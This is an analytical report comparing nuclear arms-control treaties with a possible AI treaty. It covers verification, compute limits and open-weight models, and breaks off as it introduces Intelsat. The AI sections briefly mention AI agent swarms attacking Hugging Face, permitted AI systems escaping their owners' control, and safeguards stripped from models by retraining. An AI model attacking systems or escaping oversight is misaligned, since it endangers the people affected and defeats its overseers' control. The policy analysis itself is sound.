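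## How did later treaties between rivals limit nuclear arms?

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments gave up on putting atomic energy under a single international owner. They kept their own weapons and nuclear plants, and agreed to narrower limits on what they would build, test or share. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) exist to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Most of the other agreements in the table limited only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia.

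| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Use of civilian nuclear material for weapons | Accounts, seals, cameras and inspections | Still operating |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own aircraft, satellites and sensors | In force |
| NPT, 1968 | Nuclear weapons outside five countries | IAEA inspections | In force, but North Korea left in 2003 |
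| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites a side, later one, with 100 interceptors each | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchange, satellites and inspections | Lapsed in 2019 |
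| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers a side | Data exchange, satellites and inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | Data exchange, satellites and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

### Limits that each side could check from home

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 gave American and Soviet leaders their first real push towards arms control, according to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. They tried to ban all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three, so they left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. The treaty needed no inspectors because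 aircraft could detect a test in the air by collecting radioactive dust downwind. It reduced fallout, but both countries moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, the two governments agreed to limit missile launchers, which again were something each could count from outside the other's territory. Silos for long-range missiles are large concrete holes that take months to build, and by 1972 satellites could photograph every one. The agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them.

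Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I didn't limit warheads. By 1975 the United States had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with new ones that carried three warheads each, which added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. The Soviet Union soon did the same.

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through, and in a crisis the defended side might be tempted to strike first. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for arms control (disarmament, stability and gaining an advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in this treaty.

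In 1983, American satellites also detected a serious violation of the ABM Treaty, an early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union agreed to take the radar down. It could safely wait six years because the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no military advantage.

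### How inspectors checked the INF Treaty

Compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was much harder to check. Its main target was the Soviet SS-20, a three-warhead missile that could be hidden in a forest on the back of a truck. The treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy every missile in the banned range, along with the launchers and support equipment (U.S. Department of State, *INF Treaty*).

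The rival governments first exchanged lists of the number, location and technical features of their missiles and launchers, which they updated every six months. If a Soviet SS-20 missile turned up at an unlisted location, that alone would be a violation.

In the summer of 1988, inspectors checked the lists against what was at the sites. During the first 90 days, American teams made 115 inspections covering 133 sites in the Soviet Union and allied countries, and Soviet teams visited 31 sites on the American side, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

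Inspectors then watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles. Lajoie recalled in *The INF Treaty* that when rain interrupted measurements at the first Soviet elimination, several of the American inspectors he led sheltered inside the SS-20's canister. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to an inspection history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Each side could remove the nuclear warheads first and reuse the material, so the treaty eliminated missiles but not plutonium.

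New production was harder to check. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one of its stages looked like a stage of the SS-20, so American inspectors watched the factory gate around the clock for thirteen years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. For up to three years, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of missile shelters at certain bases and bring the missiles out for satellites to photograph. It could do this six times a year, and the Soviet Union had six hours to comply.

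Each side could also visit listed sites at short notice. According to FAS, each was allowed 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total. By June 1994 each had used all 105 visits it was allowed up to then. But neither side could use a visit to search a place that had never been on the list, so they had to rely on satellites and spies to find a secret factory.

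The inspections ended in 2001, although the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). More inspections might not have saved the treaty, because American intelligence had detected the missile without them and the two governments disagreed about what it could do.

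### Counting warheads

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, limited warheads as well as missiles. Inspectors could not look inside every missile, so the negotiators agreed to count each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, however many were inside. The Soviet SS-18 counted as ten. Inspectors could pick an SS-18 and check that it had no more than ten warheads, then multiply ten by the number of SS-18s to get the total for that type. Before the treaty, each side had more than 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. By the end of 2001, both were below the treaty's limit of 6,000.

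Two more agreements preceded New START. START II never took effect, and the other, which came into force in 2003, had weaker checks, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the hosts removed its nose cone. The hosts could first cover the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The treaty also limited each side to a total of 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. The rule for bombers was still generous, because each counted as one warhead. Forty B-52s counted as 40 warheads, although they could carry 800 nuclear cruise missiles.

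The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Inspections never resumed because Russia refused them after it invaded Ukraine. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the limits. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an official American finding that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The United States could have been more certain if inspections had continued.

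New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, without inspections. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that includes China, while China says the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* cites estimates of roughly 410 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones in 2023, and about 5,420 Russian ones in 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

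Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time on 19 November in Shenzhen. They promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but formal negotiations had not begun when the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) appeared in December. Some older agreements survive, such as a 1971 accord on preventing accidental nuclear war, but they do not limit arsenals, as Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* noted.

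### Why are such agreements so rare?

Weapons are expensive, so two rivals that expect to match each other should both prefer to agree on lower numbers. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they don't because governments fear inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who can confirm that a base has no banned missiles can also see where its defences are weak. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

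An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. It must make the inspected country open enough that cheating would not pay, but not so open that the other side could use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race. If N is the least openness needed to deter cheating and S is the most openness that is safe, an agreement is possible only if

N ≤ S

Suppose a country would gain 2 by cheating successfully and lose 6 if inspectors caught it. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 25%. If the country can safely allow inspections that would catch cheating up to 40% of the time, an agreement is possible. But if successful cheating would gain it 18, inspections would need a 75% chance of catching it, which is more than the country could safely allow. Better satellites can help because they let a rival see more without sending anyone into the country.

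The theory implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempted they were to cheat, by making the inspections thorough enough. It also implies that a ban is harder to check than a high limit, because a country that secretly builds ten bombs gains a great deal if its rival has none, but very little if both already have a hundred.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on several negotiations. American and Soviet officials discussed a freeze on their missile forces in 1964 but couldn't agree on one. They agreed to a similar freeze in 1972, after satellites had improved. In the first round of INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons factories. The negotiators reached a deal after replacing this proposal with narrower checks, including a sensor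 at the Votkinsk gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

The same problem arose between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and reporters could easily see a battleship under construction. They could not agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and the British government did not want anyone to discover how few weapons and supplies it had. It worried that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend France.

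These cases show that negotiators worried about exposing their secrets. The theory is better at explaining why rivals fail to reach agreements than why they abandon them. New START had inspections that both militaries had accepted for nine years, but it expired after the war in Ukraine and China's nuclear build-up changed what the two governments wanted. The United States left the ABM Treaty even though satellites could still verify compliance. Safe inspections seem necessary for many agreements, but they can't keep governments in agreements they no longer want.

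### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, and they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together despite the Cold War. Hatz reports the RAND researchers' view that the two could cooperate on the treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and saw a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

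The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives special status to the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts IAEA inspections. In return, those members may use civilian nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

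A country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts by weighing containers and analysing samples. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency aims to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. If the plutonium is in a form that can go into a bomb quickly, the aim is to notice within about a month. Inspectors can't stop anyone from taking it, but they can report the loss to the UN Security Council while other governments still have time to act.

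Critics call the bargain unequal. Five countries may keep their bombs, while the others must forgo them for good and let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. The promise to disarm has no deadline. Carl Robichaud, who runs a philanthropic programme on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons two decades after the treaty was signed. India has never joined, and its leaders have called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

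The complaint is fair, but the countries without bombs may still have made a good deal. Each of them is safer if its neighbours have no bombs either, and the treaty gives them a way to reassure one another. Many also have the protection of a nuclear ally. In 1995 the members agreed to keep the treaty in force indefinitely. The countries without bombs thus gave up their best means of pressing the five to disarm, which was the threat to let the treaty expire.

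The NPT was weak at first. Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence, because France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes did not join. India's nuclear test in 1974 frightened other governments into doing more. Exporters of nuclear equipment agreed to require their customers to accept inspections, and the treaty's membership roughly doubled between its early years and 1975. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

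### Three failures

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and later ran a secret bomb programme. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s, but checked only the material Iraq had declared, while scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, but it applies only in the about 140 countries that have accepted it.

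In the 1980s, Iraq would probably have refused more intrusive inspections because it had a weapons programme to hide. Coe and Vaynman say that it had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his security service. Such inspections could still have got Saddam killed, because the service that hid his weapons programmes also guarded his life, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

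North Korea's case was more a failure of enforcement than of detection. In 1992 it declared a tiny amount of plutonium. The IAEA analysed samples and found that North Korea must have produced plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two waste sites, and in 1993 it threatened to leave the NPT. It froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal broke down in 2002. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than ten years' warning but were unwilling to risk a war in which North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul.

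The Soviet Union cheated on a much larger scale under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which it had helped to write. The convention bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

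Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then, President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible. The same government that ran this programme let Americans watch the gate at Votkinsk, which suggests that inspections made a difference. But missiles are also far easier to find than germs in a laboratory.

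The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile governments will not limit the weapons they most need, and that the United States tolerates violations to keep arms control going. The INF Treaty fits the second claim quite well, since the United States stayed in it for five years after accusing Russia of breaking it. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a counterexample, because American pressure got the Soviet Union to remove it.

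### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, says that treaties "arguably" kept the arms race from getting worse. The caution is sensible, because nobody can know what the superpowers would have built without the treaties. SALT I mostly froze forces that the two sides already had or were building. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both governments used arms control to protect their shared dominance of world politics, so they may have agreed mainly to limits that suited them.

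The United States and the Soviet Union also made large cuts without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. They did not agree on any inspections. The Cold War was ending and both wanted fewer weapons, so some of the cuts under START I would probably have happened anyway.

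What governments did after a treaty ended is better evidence that it had restrained them. Sixteen days after the INF Treaty lapsed, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a range the treaty had banned. After leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, it built interceptors in Alaska to defend the whole country. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed, but the treaty had banned both their location and their purpose. By the time the United States left each treaty, the treaty was evidently keeping it from doing something it wanted to do.

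The NPT's effect is hard to measure because countries with no interest in the bomb are the most likely to join. Robichaud thinks most countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against building one. Sometimes an ally forced that decision. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to give up a secret weapons programme. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust statistically for how willing each country seemed to be to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. That is reasonable evidence that the treaty helped, though researchers can't measure a government's secret intentions directly.

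The end of New START provides another test of whether such treaties restrain the United States and Russia. Both countries have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, has warned that Russia could do so faster. If both stay near the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for several years, they were probably content with that number anyway.

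## Which differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter for a treaty?

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons would make a treaty between rivals harder, a few would make it easier, and others change what a treaty should limit. Critics of the nuclear analogy often cite such differences, most of them real, to argue that nuclear history is a poor guide.

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found the 43 works in her review by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then checking reference lists. She kept works that used a nuclear case or theory to give advice about AI, and left out those that only discussed whether the comparison was a good one. The works fall into four groups: the first attempts to control atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

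Hatz argues that we can learn from an analogy even where two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, as when some strategists adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could sabotage the other's AI facilities and so deter it from rushing to build superintelligence. An analogy can also warn us that a policy that succeeded for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. And it can make bold proposals respectable, as the events of 1946 did.

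She is right about these uses, but her selection method favoured people who find the comparison worthwhile, so the review can't show how many researchers reject it. The comparison may also be a good source of concepts but a bad guide to writing a treaty, depending on how each property of the technology affects what governments can limit and check.

### Chips and uranium

Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent input. Compute comes closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms can do more with fewer chips.

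The supply chain for AI chips is narrower than the one for nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. By contrast, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of civilian equipment that is under export control because it could help make a bomb. The nuclear figure comes from a 2019 study and the AI figure from a 2024 one, so the exact numbers may have changed.

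These figures show how few factories a treaty would have to cover, but not how easily inspectors could track millions of chips after the factories sold them. Still, a treaty could survive the loss of a few hundred chips because a frontier training run needs at least tens of thousands, whereas eight kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb.

Chips are also harder to stockpile than plutonium, which stays usable for a very long time. Belfield points out that new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months, so a country that loses access to new chips soon falls behind.

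Nuclear technology has spread too. Uranium is fairly common but hard to enrich. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a supplier to Urenco, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. Export controls on chips only buy time, as AI Frontiers argues, but nuclear export controls often did no more, and governments still found the time useful.

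The companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These friendly governments could therefore deny advanced chips to others without a treaty. Denying them to China also gives it a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which Belfield thought in 2024 was years if not decades away. Once China could make enough good chips, limits on its AI would need its consent, and inspectors would have to count chips at Chinese factories, as Americans once counted missiles at Votkinsk.

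### What inspectors can find

Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that routine inspections can expose secret nuclear work by detecting tiny traces of nuclear material. Software leaves no such traces, so they conclude that the IAEA's methods would not work for AI.

Traces of nuclear work help only where inspectors are allowed to look, as Iraq showed at Tuwaitha. Companies train frontier models in buildings that can be seen, even though the software itself is invisible. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the biggest nuclear power plants produce. Satellites can see the halls, cooling equipment and power lines of such a site long before it opens.

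Satellite photographs can't show what a data centre's chips are doing. American analysts could learn nearly everything they needed to verify SALT I from photographs of missile silos, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks just like one answering customers' questions. An AI treaty would therefore need some access to the sites or the chips, which raises Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspectors learning too much.

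### Copies

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think one of the main reasons the nuclear model fails for AI is how easily AI can be copied. It is relatively easy to notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across a border. But once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and it is cheap to remove the safeguards by training the model a little further.

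Some kinds of arms control are nearly impossible for AI because models can be copied. American inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy its SS-20s, but nobody could be sure that a government had deleted every copy of a model's weights. A treaty has to act before copies spread, by limiting what developers train or by keeping the weights at a few guarded sites. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments might control who builds the most advanced models, and their argument about copying is a good reason to concentrate on controlling development.

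A stolen or downloaded model also needs compute to run. Someone with a few chips could ask it questions, but could not run a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July. Limits on compute therefore still have some effect after a model leaks, but that effect shrinks as models become cheaper to run.

### How long could control of compute last?

A limit on compute would become less useful as developers learned to train equally capable models with less. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

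Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes an amount of compute C today, that a violator could hide an amount D from inspectors, and that the amount needed halves every h months. A limit then works for about

h × log₂(C/D) months

If training a model with the ability takes 100,000 chips and inspectors could miss a site with 1,000, the requirement has to fall a hundredfold before someone can train the model in secret. That takes about 6.6 halvings, or four and a half years if the requirement halves every eight months. If it halves every four months, it takes a little over two years. A violator could also run the hidden chips for a year instead of three months, which would shorten the four and a half years to about three. Better chips would shorten it further.

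Inspectors can regain some of this time by getting better at finding small sites. If they could detect 100 chips instead of 1,000, the limit would last another 27 months at the slower rate. Governments can also lower the limit every year, but a lower limit covers more ordinary businesses, which requires more inspections and exposes more secrets.

Downloading a finished model avoids the need to train one, so it matters how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leaders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found in November 2024 that the gap was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it put the average at about three months. The open-weight Kimi K3 ranks 22nd on Arena, which suggests that the gap has not closed since, though a ranking doesn't translate into months.

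If open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, a dangerous ability that appeared in a closed model in January could be free to download by April, well before diplomats could negotiate limits on it. So a treaty would have to limit models that don't exist yet, and bind the developers of open-weight models from the start. If it bound only the leading companies, the others would soon catch up and could then overtake them. The others might slow down somewhat once the leaders did, because they learn a good deal from the leaders' published methods and from the answers the leaders' models give.

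The falling cost of running AI models also matters. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions had been falling about 40-fold a year, with rates on other tests ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. At 40-fold, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and less than a dollar in two. These estimates are more than a year old, and the rates may have changed.

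AI Frontiers adds that if open-weight models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments will have less need to amass controlled chips. This is a strong argument against trying to stop the spread of abilities that open-weight models already have, but a much weaker one against limiting the training of more dangerous models, provided that training them still takes enormous amounts of compute. Belfield admits that his proposals would make much less sense if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved sharply or if companies could spread a training run over many small sites.

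### Limiting something useful

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, while AI is useful in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero note that a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They contrast this with nuclear work, where the line between peaceful and military uses is less sharp than they suggest. France, for example, separates plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel for its power stations, and the consultants of 1946 gave up on inspection because the two kinds of work overlapped so much.

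A treaty that limited only the largest training runs would leave most uses of AI unrestricted. Belfield and his colleagues estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the limits need not affect phones or laptops. Companies could also keep selling their existing models. The NPT similarly let countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

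Governments would still give up whatever the next models might have earned or discovered, which could be a great deal. Their experience with nuclear weapons is a poor guide here. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian version of a September 2026 article from the American magazine of that name, notes that Sweden and Switzerland abandoned their nuclear weapons programmes because of the cost. Unlike a bomb, frontier AI earns companies tens of billions of dollars a year, so expense alone will not persuade many governments to stop.

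### Where to draw the line

A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even a crude weapon changes how the country's enemies treat it. AI Frontiers argues that AI is more like engines or electricity, because its strategic value rises gradually with performance. There is no obvious point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to ban.

Arms control has worked with arbitrary limits before. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and nothing special happens at 500. The negotiators needed a limit that both sides could measure. A limit of 10^26 operations could serve the same purpose for AI, but somebody would have to decide what counts towards it. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay on lessons from nuclear verification for AI, calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)". A company might, for example, stop at nine-tenths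 of the limit and then improve the model with a long series of smaller runs, or use another model to produce its training data.

Because AI capability increases gradually, a company that slightly exceeds a treaty's limit gets only a slightly better model, so inspectors don't have to catch every small violation. A secret bomb in a country that has promised to have none is far more serious. AI Frontiers concedes that even a small AI violation could matter enormously if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting lead.

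A harder problem, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that AI's advantages don't level off. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads, which helped the superpowers accept cuts under START I. An AI developer may believe that the next model will be much more valuable than the last, and so never decide that it has enough.

### Companies and deadlines

Governments designed and own all nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable AI models built in 2023, with 51 from companies and two from governments. A government that signs a treaty on AI must therefore control companies that didn't sign it.

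In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks), Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. The executives can release models that others might use to harm millions, but they have no democratic mandate. Gibbons concludes that only rules covering every company will reduce the danger. A foreign government that signed a treaty with Washington would want such rules too.

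Private ownership does not rule out international inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors visit private chemical plants. That ban cost the chemical industry little, because the industry made its money from other products. A limit on AI training would stop AI companies from making their next product, so they would probably fight it harder. They could also object that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. American drug companies made that objection in the 1990s when they lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

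*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic law probably has to come first, but negotiations could help produce it. Legislators who worry about losing to China may be more willing to restrain American companies if Beijing is ready to restrain its own.

The pace of AI development is a problem for any treaty with fixed limits. New START kept the same limits for fifteen years, and the IAEA took more than a decade from its founding to agree on a standard inspection arrangement. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier, by Belfield's figures. If legislatures had to ratify every change to the limits, an AI treaty would usually be out of date. They could instead approve a procedure that let a technical body adjust them within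 set bounds.

Klyman and Piliero would rather limit behaviour, because such rules last longer as technology changes. Their examples include the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restrained how warships behaved near each other and required warning of dangerous manoeuvres, but did not limit the ships themselves. They suggest that governments could give notice of large training runs. This would be easy to begin and might build some trust. They also cite a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets by hacking. American officials said in 2018 that China had broken that promise, and a promise about behaviour would not prevent an attack that nobody ordered.

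### Do governments agree about the danger?

In 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that worrying about one distracted people from existing harms. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 have weakened their case, although nobody has shown that a catastrophe is likely. According to the Foreign Affairs article that Minval Politika reproduced, AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima, and incidents like these attacks are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure.

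However, the bombing of Hiroshima did not quickly lead to a treaty. The Baruch Plan failed within eighteen months, and the first US-Soviet limit on nuclear testing came eighteen years after the bombing, following the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments knew in 1946 what the bomb could do, but they disagreed about who should take the first risk.

Governments can also take a danger seriously before it causes harm. In the 1980s scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Nobody had seen one, but Gorbachev later said that these calculations had encouraged him to seek disarmament. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* likens the danger from AI to nuclear winter rather than to a sudden attack, a comparison which it warns encourages all-or-nothing thinking. If that is right, American and Chinese scientists could do a lot to prepare the way for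 a treaty by agreeing on how to measure the danger.

### Weapons that stay where they are

A missile stays in its silo until somebody launches it. The US Defense Department uses the term "surety" for keeping its nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Gibbons uses the July attack to argue that surety is much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. That seems right, even though control of nuclear weapons has sometimes been alarmingly poor. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

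An AI treaty needs safety standards for the systems it allows, as well as a ceiling on their size. SALT I let each side keep more than a thousand missile launchers, which was tolerable because missiles don't launch themselves. Equal limits on AI would not protect either side if a permitted system escaped its owner's control.

Governments might share some safety technology even without a treaty. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They hope someone will invent an equivalent for AI. Hatz reports a study by Jeffrey Ding which found that governments needed more trust to share more complex nuclear safety technologies, because explaining them could reveal secrets. Methods for controlling AI may be as sensitive, since they can also make a model more useful.

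*The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes the AI race as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the worst outcome for both is a crash. Kluth thinks this is more frightening than a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where rivals can learn to cooperate. But in a game of chicken, a government that cheats on a treaty endangers itself.

Suppose a government values a decisive lead in AI at 10 and losing control of its own system at −100. Racing is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of losing control is below about 9%, so a government that estimates 2% will want to race and one that estimates 20% will not. Inspectors can reassure the cautious government that its rival has stopped, but they can't persuade the confident one to stop. Evidence about how often systems escape control might persuade it, especially if its own scientists collected that evidence.

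### Which nuclear lessons apply to AI?

| Lesson from nuclear arms control | Does it transfer? | On what condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Control the scarce input | For a few years | Dangerous models still need many advanced chips, and few companies can make those chips |
| Limit what satellites can see | Partly | Inspectors can also learn what the chips are doing |
| Destroy weapons that already exist | Rarely | The weights have never left a few guarded sites |
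| Offer peaceful use in return for restraint | Yes | The treaty leaves existing models and ordinary computing alone |
| Choose a line that both sides can measure, even an arbitrary one | Yes | The definition covers later improvements to a model |
| Let governments promise restraint | Not yet in the United States | The law lets the government stop a company's training run |
| Fix the limits for a decade or more | No | None; a technical body has to be able to adjust them |
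| Let each side keep equal forces | Partly | The systems that each side keeps stay under its control |
| Share safety technology with a rival | Partly | Explaining it reveals little that would help the rival to build stronger AI |

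## How could democracies build and own AI together?

Democracies could build frontier AI together without waiting for a treaty with China. The most detailed plan comes from the research group Forethought and copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would have just over half the votes but would need its allies' agreement for the most important decisions.

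### How Intelsat worked

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy promised a global satellite network. The United States could have built one alone. According to William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it wanted partners because it hoped to win friends in developing countries, and imposing a system would have undermined that goal. It also wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a network that served mainly rich countries.

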